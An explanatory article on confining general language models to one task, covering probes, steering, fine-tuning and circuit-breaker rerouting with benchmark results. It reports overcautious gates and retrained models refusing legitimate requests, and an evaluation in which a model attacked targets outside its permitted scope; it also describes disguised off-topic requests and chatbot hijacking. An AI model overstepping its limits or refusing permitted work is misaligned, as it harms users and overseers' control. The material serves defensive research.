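# Using a language model's internal representations to keep it on topic and on task

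## What it means to confine a general model to one job

Scoping means restricting a general-purpose language model to one job, so that it answers requests that belong to the job and declines the rest. Companies need scoping because they rarely train their own models for chatbots. A retailer or bank typically takes a model that can already write poems, debug code and explain tax law, and adds a system prompt, a page of instructions about the job that the model reads before every conversation. The chatbot it puts on its website can therefore still do those unrelated tasks.

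Users quickly find that a chatbot deployed for one job will also do others. *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, in The Information, reported that Sierra, a startup whose software runs customer-service chatbots, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got the Gap.com chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. One of the article's reporters then tried the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company. It recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people and responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got injured. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that developers discovered the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant would write Python code, and that one of them connected it to a programming tool as a free substitute for paid services.

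### A small permitted set

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, give the task a formal definition. Let *D* be the set of queries that the deployed system should handle, *R* the set of proper answers, and ⊥ a special mark that stands for rejection. A scoped model is a function *f* such that

*f*(*q*) ∈ *R* if *q* ∈ *D*, and *f*(*q*) = ⊥ if *q* ∉ *D*.

Queries in *D* are in scope and all others are out of scope. Scoping is harder than sorting texts into two groups because the answers to in-scope queries must also stay as good as they were. For example, a shop assistant that declines every off-topic question but now gives worse advice about shoes has failed.

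Scoping also differs from the refusals that AI companies train into their models for safety. A safety-trained model should refuse a small set of requests, such as those for weapons instructions, and answer nearly everything else. Yunis and colleagues point out that scoping reverses this, since the model should answer only a narrow set of requests and refuse all others.

Confining a general model to one job is difficult for two reasons. First, nobody can collect a representative sample of all out-of-scope requests, so a method that learns from examples has to handle kinds of request it never met in training. Second, most of the forbidden requests are ones a general assistant should answer. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training for helpfulness, which leaves the model with a strong tendency to answer, and the system prompt has to overcome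 this tendency.

Out-of-scope requests also differ in how far they are from the assistant's job. For a flight-booking assistant, a chemistry exercise is far from the job, while a question about visa rules is close to it. The visa question resembles in-scope requests in subject and style, and people who book flights do ask it.

The definition's one weakness is that it gives each query a single label. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the operator's policies. These queries produced errors about three times as often as the others. Suppose a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to order, and the chatbot may describe the food but not give personal medical advice. The right response is then a partial answer, which a rule that can only output "answer" or "decline"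 cannot express.

### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it based on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The hidden state at the last token of a question has to carry enough information about the whole question for the model to begin its reply, so researchers often read that one. Alternatively, they average the hidden states of all the tokens.

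A linear probe is the simplest way to read it. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

*s*(*h*) = *w* · *h* + *b*.

A gate then declines the request if the score *s* exceeds a threshold. An optimiser fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples without changing the language model. If the probe separates new in-scope and out-of-scope requests well, the model encodes the boundary linearly, meaning that a flat surface in the space of hidden states divides the two kinds. The separation may still rest on something other than topic. For example, a probe fitted to chatty customer messages on one side and exam questions on the other can do well just by detecting exam questions.

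Subtracting the average hidden state of the in-scope examples from that of the out-of-scope examples gives a direction, called the difference of means, without fitting any weights. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, and in-scope requests averaged (1, 3) while out-of-scope requests averaged (4, 1), the direction would be *v* = (3, −2). A new request at (3, 2) would score 3·3 − 2·2 = 5. The midpoint between the two averages would score 3.5, so a gate with its threshold there would decline the request.

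A direction can also serve to change behaviour. Steering replaces the hidden state *h* with

*h* + *αv*

while the model generates its reply, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. If *v* is the difference between hidden states that precede a refusal and hidden states that precede an answer, a positive *α* makes refusal more likely. Applied to every request, it makes refusal of valid requests more likely too, and this is the reason for conditional variants that add the vector only when the request looks out of scope.

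Single entries of a hidden state *h* seldom mean anything to a human reader. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites *h* as a weighted sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that a feature then corresponds to something a person can name, such as cooking or contract law.

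The usual alternative to using internal representations is output-level training, which works on the model's text. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs requests with the desired replies, here either a good answer or a fixed refusal, and adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources either method needs. They keep each large weight matrix fixed and train a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

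An engineer can use a model's internals to keep it on task in three ways. A gate reads the hidden states and blocks unwanted requests, ideally before the model starts to reply. It leaves the model unchanged, but relies entirely on a single decision to block or allow each request. Steering changes the hidden states during generation, which changes the reply itself. Retraining changes the weights so that unwanted requests produce different hidden states from the start, and nothing extra has to run afterwards. All three require access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually do not have. Such companies can use only instructions and text filters.

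### Why a good gate can still turn away the wrong people

Tests of gates often report two numbers, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the probability that a gate gives a random out-of-scope request a higher score than a random in-scope one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold. FPR@95 measures over-rejection, which is the rejection of in-scope requests. It is the share of in-scope requests that the gate rejects when the threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests.

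The share of out-of-scope queries a gate catches and the share of valid queries it wrongly rejects don't reflect how often out-of-scope queries arrive. In a working deployment, most customers probably ask about the product. Suppose 95% of 10,000 queries are in scope, and a gate catches 95% of the out-of-scope queries but wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. It rejects 475 of the 500 out-of-scope queries and 475 of the 9,500 valid ones, so half of the queries it rejects are valid.

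In general, if a share *π* of requests is out of scope, the gate catches a share *c* of those, and it rejects a share *e* of the valid ones, then the proportion of its rejections that are correct is

*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*e*).

The same gate is right in 95% of its rejections on a test set with equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope requests, but in 16% of them when 1% of traffic is out of scope. Lowering the over-rejection rate *e* helps far more than raising *c*. If *e* were 1%, the gate in the example would make 475 correct rejections and only 95 mistaken ones. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of probes for this purpose, similarly argues that off-topic rejection requires calibrating a gate for a service, not merely scoring requests offline.

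### How far instructions get on their own

None of this would be necessary if a clear system prompt were enough to keep a model on its job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it is, using 21 assistants that include a medical appointment scheduler, a bank helper and a human-resources helper. Each system prompt gives the assistant's role, what it may and must not do, rules against attempts to override the prompt, a standard reply for out-of-scope requests, and examples of answers and refusals. GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions per assistant, and a question stayed in the set only if three human annotators all agreed that it was in scope.

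The 3,351 far out-of-scope questions come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. To make near out-of-scope questions, Lei and colleagues had Llama-3.3 70B rewrite every exam question for every assistant, so that it looked like part of that assistant's normal work but still asked for the same thing. In the paper's example, the appointment scheduler declines to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction. When the question is reworded as a request to classify a Ms. Johnson's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit, the scheduler answers 17/2.

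The table gives English results for ten of the models as percentages. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates, so a model that refuses everything scores low.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Far out-of-scope refused | Near out-of-scope refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
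| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 93.3 | 39.4 | 10.8 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

Models fail to refuse out-of-scope questions mainly when the questions have been rewritten to disguise them. Qwen-3 235B refuses nearly every plain exam question but fewer than a third of the rewritten ones. Size helps only up to a point, since the 8B model of the same family refuses more of the rewritten questions (46%) than the 235B model does. Step-by-step reasoning has no consistent effect. With it, Qwen-3 32B's refusal rate on plain out-of-scope questions drops from 97% to 38%, but the 30B reasoning model refuses 93% of the rewritten ones,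 compared with 24% for its non-reasoning counterpart.

Answering one question it should have refused also makes a model more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues tested this with the human-resources helper by giving each model a rewritten question it had previously answered, then testing it again in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate on the helper's rewritten questions fell from 69% to 3%.

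The two best models look equal on the overall score, but they differ in how often they refuse legitimate queries. For 10,000 queries, 95% of them in scope and the rest plain out-of-scope questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates imply about 500 correct refusals and about 500 mistaken ones, while Claude Opus 4.1's imply 476 and 18. Claude Opus 4.1 is clearly the better assistant for a shop.

However, the near questions in this benchmark are exam questions rewritten to look relevant to the assistant's job, and few patients would send one to an appointment scheduler. A patient might well ask whether to stop taking a tablet before the appointment, but the benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle realistic questions like that. Five models that answered both the original and rewritten versions of the bank helper's questions chose the same option only 73% to 77% of the time, so the rewriting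 either made the questions harder or changed the meaning of some.

### Better prompts, and newer models

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that each add an instruction after the user's message. In Q-ground, they told the model to rewrite the query in its shortest form and respond to that, which tends to remove the disguise. In P-ground, they told it to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Q-ground raised the overall score by up to 23 points. P-ground raised it by 41 points for Llama-3.3 70B and 27 for Qwen-3 30B, and Llama still accepted 98% of in-scope questions.

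Other models got worse under P-ground. Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 74% to 37%, and its score fell by 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance fell from 97% to 57%. Mistral 24B improved in English but accepted only 19% of in-scope questions in Hindi. A company would have to test the added sentence on its own model and in each of its customers' languages.

Dong and colleagues strengthened the system prompt's effect by adjusting the model's output. At each step, their method computes the model's scores for every possible next token twice, once under the company's prompt and once under a generic one. It then adds *α* times the difference to the scores under the company's prompt. Steering does the same arithmetic on the model's internal representations. On a sample of OffTopicEval, Llama-3.1 8B refused 18% of far out-of-scope questions without the method, 61%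 at *α* = 1 and 81% at *α* = 2. Its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 99% to 73% and then to 44%. Acceptance fell for all five models in their table, although Dong and colleagues describe it as stable.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Tests on later models suggest that large ones, at least, now mostly handle simple requests correctly, and that the remaining problem is harder requests. Liu and colleagues gave five models requests that involved a single company policy, and error rates were between 2% and 4%. When a request involved several policies, the rates rose to between 16% and 49%. Among all nine models in the study, GPT-5.5 did best, with an error rate of 15.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in 27% of cases. In the same kind of test, the public chatbots of three American cities gave 44 wrong responses out of 90, but Liu and colleagues design their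 queries to provoke errors, so this result doesn't estimate the error rate in everyday use.

Deliberate pressure can also still make models break their limits. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of adversarial requests for things the company had prohibited. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 with simulated users who had plausible motives, such as a student whose assignment is due in an hour. Failures clustered where the role required the model to withhold help the user was asking for. Even a very capable model can overstep an explicit limit. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope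 made OpenAI's model attack unlisted targets much less often, but did not stop it.

Smaller open models, by contrast, are cheap to run but do poorly even on plain questions. Yunis and colleagues, working with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, likewise found system prompts insufficient. These are also the models whose hidden states a company can access.

Lei and colleagues made a first attempt at that, on three models and two assistants. They wrote an inverted system prompt, which told the model to reject in-scope questions and accept the others. They then ran 15 in-scope questions under both the original and inverted prompts, and built a steering vector from the differences between the hidden states. After a search for the best layer and strength (*α*) in each of the six cases, the overall score rose in all of them, by 3 to 17 points. The choice of questions may explain why the best *α*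 was negative for Ministral 8B but positive for Phi-4 and Qwen-3 4B. Because every question was in scope, the original prompt led to an answer and the inverted one to a refusal, so the vector mixes "follow the correct policy" with "answer". These conflict on out-of-scope questions, where the correct policy is to refuse.

Output-level training did worse in their experiments. They fine-tuned two models with low-rank adapters on 2,000 questions spread over ten assistants, half in scope and half out. Gemma-3 27B lost 6 points, and Qwen-3 4B fell from 51 to 9 because it started answering almost everything. The aim was ambitious, though, because they wanted one model to respect whatever scope its prompt described. A company whose assistant has a single fixed job can train for that job alone.

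## Representation rerouting: disrupting the hidden states of unwanted requests

Output-level training makes refusals more likely, but the model can still write the answers it was trained to withhold, and a cleverly worded request may get one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to remove that ability. They trained models so that the hidden states behind harmful text stop producing usable text, however the user phrases the request. They called the general approach circuit breaking and their main version of it representation rerouting. They targeted requests for things such as malware and fraud. Yunis and colleagues later tried the same training for scoping.

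### Two sets of text and two losses

The method needs two sets of examples. The circuit-breaker set contains text that the model should become unable to write. Zou and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions generate short harmful requests and answers to them, then removed any that closely resembled the benchmark they planned to use. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before. Theirs combined ordinary instructional conversations with XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but mostly aren't.

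Llama-3 8B already refused most harmful requests, and disrupting its hidden states when it was about to refuse would damage that behaviour. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from the circuit-breaker set and kept the harmful answers, so that the model processed harmful text without a chance to refuse first. This cut the rate of harmful answers in their tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set. Without those refusals, the rate was only 0.6%, but the quality of ordinary conversation was lower.

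Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other receives low-rank adapters on every weight matrix from layer 0 to layer 20. At each step both copies read the same examples, and the training compares their hidden states at layers 10 and 20. Let *h* be a hidden state in the frozen copy and *h*′ the corresponding one in the adapted copy. For text from the retain set, the loss is the distance between them:

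retain loss = ‖*h* − *h*′‖.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write this loss with the distance squared. In both forms it is zero only if the hidden state has not moved. For text from the circuit-breaker set, the loss is

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), where cos(*h*, *h*′) = *h* · *h*′ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*h*′‖).

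The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training gradually shifts weight from the rerouting loss to the retain loss. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight *αt*/2*T*. Zou and colleagues set *α* to 10 for Llama-3, so the weights start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 each. Training therefore mostly disrupts the hidden states of harmful text at first, then increasingly repairs the damage this does to those of ordinary text.

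The procedure took 150 steps with batches of 16, so it used at most 2,400 examples from each set, and it ran in 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Other models may need more steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 500 in its replication because the models it studied took longer to reroute harmful text without losing performance on the retain set.

### Why the output breaks down

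The rerouting loss pushes a representation away from its original direction without specifying a new one, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the original model represents a harmful request as *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, *h*′ is the same vector, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves *h*′ to (5, 0), both fall to (3·5 + 4·0)/(5·5) = 0.6. At (4, −3), the cosine is (3·4 − 4·3)/(5·5) = 0, so the vectors are at a right angle and the loss is at its minimum of 0.

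However, the loss is also zero at (−4, 3), at (40, −30), and at (−3, −4), where the cosine is −1 and the maximum replaces it with 0. The formula does not favour any of these points over the others, and none of them has to correspond to a refusal, or to any sentence. A real hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it.

The layers above then receive hidden states unlike those of any normal text, and the model's output often makes no sense. Zou and colleagues report that the model commonly begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless output before it reveals anything useful. Simko and colleagues also saw replies degenerate into something like a stutter. The vectors often became much longer as well. The cosine does not depend on length, so a jump to somewhere like (40, −30) is realistic.

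Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the hidden states towards a random vector. Training failed on Llama-3 when the vector was fixed. It worked when they drew a new vector with positive entries at each step, but 9.7% of answers were still harmful, compared with 2.5% with the cosine loss. They suggested that future work try more meaningful targets, such as the direction associated with refusal.

Refusals in the retain set partly fill this gap. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also includes them in training, argues that the two losses together move most harmful hidden states to where refusals already are. A model that refused well before this training can therefore still reply politely, while one that didn't is more likely to produce nonsense.

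### The original safety results

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, under ten conditions that ranged from plain requests to strong attempts to get around the model's training. Rerouting cut the average share of harmful answers from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3. For plain requests alone, the share fell from 57.8% to 4.9% for Mistral and from 12.4% to 1.2% for Llama-3.

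General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. The largest drop on any test was about two points, on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. By comparison, an earlier version of Mistral trained against one kind of attack scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench and still gave harmful answers 31.7% of the time.

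The method also worked on a model that acts through software tools. When the circuit-breaker set included examples of harmful tool use, Llama-3 complied with 8% of 100 requests for harmful actions, down from 58%, and its score for ordinary tool use rose slightly.

To test whether a probe could do the same job without retraining the model, Zou and colleagues fitted probes to the same two sets of text. Each probe scored the hidden state of every token as the model wrote its reply. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply and replaced it with a refusal. They set the threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did. The table gives percentages, with harmful answers averaged over five conditions.

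| Safeguard | Llama-3: harmful answers | Llama-3: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6 | 2.2 | 80.6 | 2.0 |
| Linear probe | 9.0 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 3.6 |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Rerouting | 3.1 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 3.4 |

Rerouting did best on both models, but the linear probe alone removed about three quarters of the harmful answers. The models must therefore encode the boundary between harmful and harmless text at least roughly linearly. The small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, closed much of the remaining gap on Mistral. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, the test somewhat favored the probes because none of the attacks was designed to evade them.

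### Harmless requests that the retrained models refuse

General benchmarks barely measure over-rejection, because few exam questions look like harmful requests. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted both the usual refusal phrases and very unnatural text as refusals, since a rerouted model may reject a request by producing nonsense. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. They defend these increases by pointing out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

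Results were much worse in tests with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues retrained Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers, adding multi-turn harmful conversations to the training data, and tested it on four sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The average refusal rate rose from 9% to 35%. On OR-Bench, one of the four, it rose from 8% to 36%, and on PHTest from 14% to 52%. A question about how methamphetamine harms the body is typical of the requests at risk of refusal, because its hidden states are close to those of harmful requests about the drug.

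Output-level training also had this problem. With the same conversations, supervised fine-tuning on refusals brought the average to 37% and preference optimisation to 27%. Rerouting was therefore no worse overall than ordinary fine-tuning at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones, though it did worst of the methods on OR-Bench.

The choice of retain set seems to matter a great deal. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 that Zou and colleagues had released. It answered 52% of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset, compared with 92% for the original Llama-3. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker model on data that included WildJailbreak, it answered 89%. The released model's retain set had included another dataset, XSTest, and there it answered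 86% of the harmless prompts, compared with 85% for the original.

These findings are compatible with the low refusal rates on WildChat. Most everyday requests don't sound dangerous, so a model can refuse few requests overall and still refuse half of those that do. A company would need to know how many of its customers ask dangerous-sounding questions, which a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, probably gets every day.

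### Changing the loss and the destination

Later work found that circuit breakers are an incomplete defence, and several research groups changed the training to repair particular weaknesses.

To reduce over-rejection, Lu and colleagues developed X-Boundary, which adds a third loss. The loss uses pairs of texts: a refusal of a harmful request, and a helpful answer to a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. It penalises any positive cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two texts. Since harmful hidden states tend to end up near those of refusals, this also separates harmful requests from the harmless requests that resemble them. On Llama-3, X-Boundary resisted harmful conversations about as well as circuit breakers did, but its average refusal rate on the four sets of harmless prompts was 15%, compared with 35% for circuit breakers and 9% for the original model.

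RepBend, a method from Yousefpour and colleagues, moves harmful hidden states as far as possible from their original positions and adds a loss term that makes the hidden states of different harmful requests similar to one another. The model then tends to give one consistent refusal instead of varied nonsense. Another term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to those of the original model. Across eight kinds of attack on Llama-3, the RepBend model gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time on average, compared with 8.6% for a model trained with circuit breakers on the same data. The two models answered the same share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

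A loss that rewards distance has no natural stopping point, though, and this makes RepBend hard to tune. Simko and colleagues found that the released RepBend model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 75% to 49%, while the circuit-breaker model still scored 75%. They proposed a loss based on relative distances. For a harmful text, it is

max(0, *d*(*h*′, *m*) − *d*(*h*′, *h*) + margin),

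where *d* is a distance and *m* is the average new hidden state of the harmful texts in the batch. The loss reaches zero once *h*′ is closer to that average than to its own old position by the chosen margin, so the pushing stops. A matching loss keeps harmless texts near their old positions and away from *m*. With this training, Llama-3 scored 74% on the mathematics problems and gave no harmful answers in two tests where circuit breakers gave 14% and 3%. Mistral remained more vulnerable, and the strongest version took up to 12 hours to train.

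Methods from 2026 redirect hidden states towards targets that already have a meaning within the model. For models with weak safety training, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) prunes the most active abilities, such as reasoning, to uncover hidden states associated with safe behaviour, then trains the full model towards those states.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, build on the finding that models have separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. They compute each as a difference of means, from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B the two directions are almost at a right angle, so a hidden state can register that a request is harmful without leading to a refusal. HARC trains low-rank adapters to make harmful requests score highly on both. If *p* and *q* are the cosines of the hidden states with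 the harmfulness and refusal directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

max(0, *m* − *p*) + max(0, *m* − *q*),

where *m* is now a chosen minimum. On a harmless prompt the loss penalises any positive *p* or *q*. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because harmfulness sometimes shows up only once the model has started writing, and it also trains on refusal text directly. It reduced successful attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before.

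### From a list of harms to everything except one task

Zou and colleagues argued that their method only has to cover "a well defined set" of harmful outputs, rather than anticipate every way of asking for them. In scoping, the outputs to disrupt don't form such a set. For a flight-booking assistant, they include sonnets, tax advice, Python code and chemistry exercises, which have little in common except that none is about booking flights.

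Even within the safety setting, rerouting generalized unevenly across kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested it on all six. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on, but its protection against the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime. Similarly, training a scoped model to disrupt requests for sonnets may do little to disrupt requests for tax advice, so its circuit-breaker set would have to be very varied.

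Safety training has also given chat models hidden states that distinguish harmful requests from others, as Chua and colleagues' directions and the success of the linear probe both suggest. Off-topic requests may lack such a shared feature, because no comparable training has taught the models to distinguish flight bookings from everything else, though a system prompt describing the job might produce that distinction.

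The adapter has limited capacity to learn this rerouting. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* used rank 16 in its replication, which gives the adapters on Llama-3 8B about 27.5 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's total. The correction at each weight matrix depends on only 16 weighted sums of the incoming vector, and an input for which all 16 are zero passes through unchanged. Requests for sonnets, tax advice and chemistry must therefore all produce nonzero values among those sums, while flight bookings must keep them close to zero.

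Training could also produce a simpler solution, in which the model disrupts its hidden states on every request by default and cancels the disruption for text that resembles the retain set. This would handle unfamiliar off-topic requests well. But the retain set would then determine which requests the model answers normally, so a customer with an unusual but legitimate question about a flight could get a refusal or nonsense.

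## Six ways of scoping a model, compared by IBM

Zou and colleagues designed rerouting for harmful requests, and researchers at IBM then tested how well it handles requests that are merely irrelevant. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared it with five other methods, using the same tasks and number of training examples. The version in the 2026 AAAI proceedings drops "circuit breakers" from the title, and in its abstract they favour plain supervised fine-tuning when varied examples are available. The detailed results support that advice for only some models.

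### Tasks, data and measurements

Yunis and colleagues took most of their requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection in which each task has a written instruction and many examples. They grouped the tasks into seven categories:

- sentiment analysis, such as deciding whether a film review is positive
- toxic language detection
- summarisation
- text completion
- story composition
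- dialogue generation
- program execution, in which the model works out the result of a described function.

Three more categories usually served only for testing: question answering, school math problems from GSM8K, and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as one for a lunch recipe.

A typical experiment had one category in scope. Training used 2,048 requests from that category and another 2,048 from one or more categories the model should reject. The test used 256 new requests from every category and measured how often the model rejected valid requests, requests from the reject categories it had trained on, and requests from categories absent from training. The last rate matters most to a company. A separate score measured answer quality, either as accuracy or as Rouge-L, which compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer.

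The models were Mistral 7B, IBM's Granite 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Most of the detailed experiments used only Mistral, because Yunis and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run everything on all three.

These experiments separate tasks more than topics. Requests to classify a film review and to continue a story differ in their instructions, their format and often their length. New test requests for a familiar task also reuse an instruction the model saw in training, so near-perfect rejection of familiar categories is unsurprising. A customer's off-topic request gives the model far fewer of these cues.

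### The six methods

The simplest method is a two-sentence system prompt that tells the model to answer only requests related to the named category and to reply to all others with "I cannot answer that." The other five methods keep this prompt in training and testing, so the results show what each one adds to it.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the reference answer to each valid request and the fixed refusal to each out-of-scope request. Preference optimisation trains it on both texts as a pair, with the reference answer marked as preferred for a valid request and the refusal marked as preferred for an out-of-scope one.

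Rerouting uses the valid requests as its retain set and the others as its circuit-breaker set. The sixth method applies supervised fine-tuning and then rerouting, in the hope of combining the better answers from fine-tuning with the better rejection from rerouting.

The probe leaves the language model unchanged. Yunis and colleagues run each request through the model and discard the hidden states of the first token, which are abnormally large. At each layer, they average the hidden states of the remaining tokens and scale the average to length 1, so that no layer dominates because its values are larger. They then join the averages from all layers into one vector, which for Mistral has 131,072 numbers (32 layers of 4,096 each). A two-layer neural network with 256 intermediate units takes this vector as input and classifies the request as one to accept or reject. The language model then answers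 the accepted requests.

This probe is nonlinear, since its intermediate units let it learn a curved boundary between valid requests and the rest. Its first layer alone has about 33.6 million weights, as many as a typical set of low-rank adapters. Yunis and colleagues did not test a linear version, so we can't infer from this probe's success whether a flat surface would also separate the requests.

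They also had to count rejections differently depending on the method. For the probe, they used its decision. For the others, they looked for words such as "cannot" or "sorry" in the first 30 characters of the reply. For rerouted models, they also counted a reply as a rejection if it repeated a pattern four or more times. This rule missed only one of the rejections in 90 replies that they checked by hand. Their rejection rates therefore treat a polite refusal and a stream of repeated tokens as equally good, although a company's customers would prefer the polite refusal.

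### Several permitted tasks at once

Most assistants are used for more than one kind of task, so Yunis and colleagues also tested Mistral with several categories in scope. In one experiment it had to accept the six language categories and reject program execution and mathematics problems. The other experiment swapped the two groups. The table gives percentages, with task scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

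| Method | Language tasks: score | Valid requests rejected | Unseen categories rejected | Mathematics and programs: score | Valid requests rejected | Unseen categories rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 25 | 10 | 42 | 15 | 16 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 | 1 | 28 | 26 | 0 | 52 |
| Preference optimisation | 21 | 1 | 54 | 23 | 1 | 78 |
| Probe | – | 19 | 91 | – | 4 | 93 |
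| Rerouting | 25 | 10 | 79 | 14 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then rerouting | 46 | 7 | 54 | 27 | 26 | 64 |

All five trained methods rejected at least 95% of requests from the categories they were trained to reject. But on categories not seen in training, the probe and rerouting did much better than the rest.

The table's average for language tasks covers only two unseen categories, question answering and Alpaca. The average for mathematics and programs also includes story composition and dialogue generation, which most methods rejected more easily. On question answering and Alpaca alone, the model scoped to mathematics and programs rejected 92% of requests with rerouting, 85% with the probe, 57% with preference optimisation and 34% with supervised fine-tuning, which was about the same as with the system prompt.

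When language tasks were in scope, fine-tuning made the model worse at rejecting unseen requests. It rejected 17% of question-answering requests, compared with 34% when it had only the prompt. One likely reason is that the reject examples were all mathematics and programs, so the model could do well in training by refusing only those. A question about biology is more like the permitted language tasks than like a computation.

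The probe's weakness is that it over-rejects valid requests in some categories. It rejected 53% of valid text-completion requests, 31% of dialogue requests and 24% of sentiment requests, but almost none from the other three language categories. It had trained on all six, so unfamiliar subjects can't explain these errors. Yunis and colleagues used the network's unadjusted decisions rather than choosing a threshold to limit over-rejection. A higher threshold would have let through more valid requests, but also more unseen ones.

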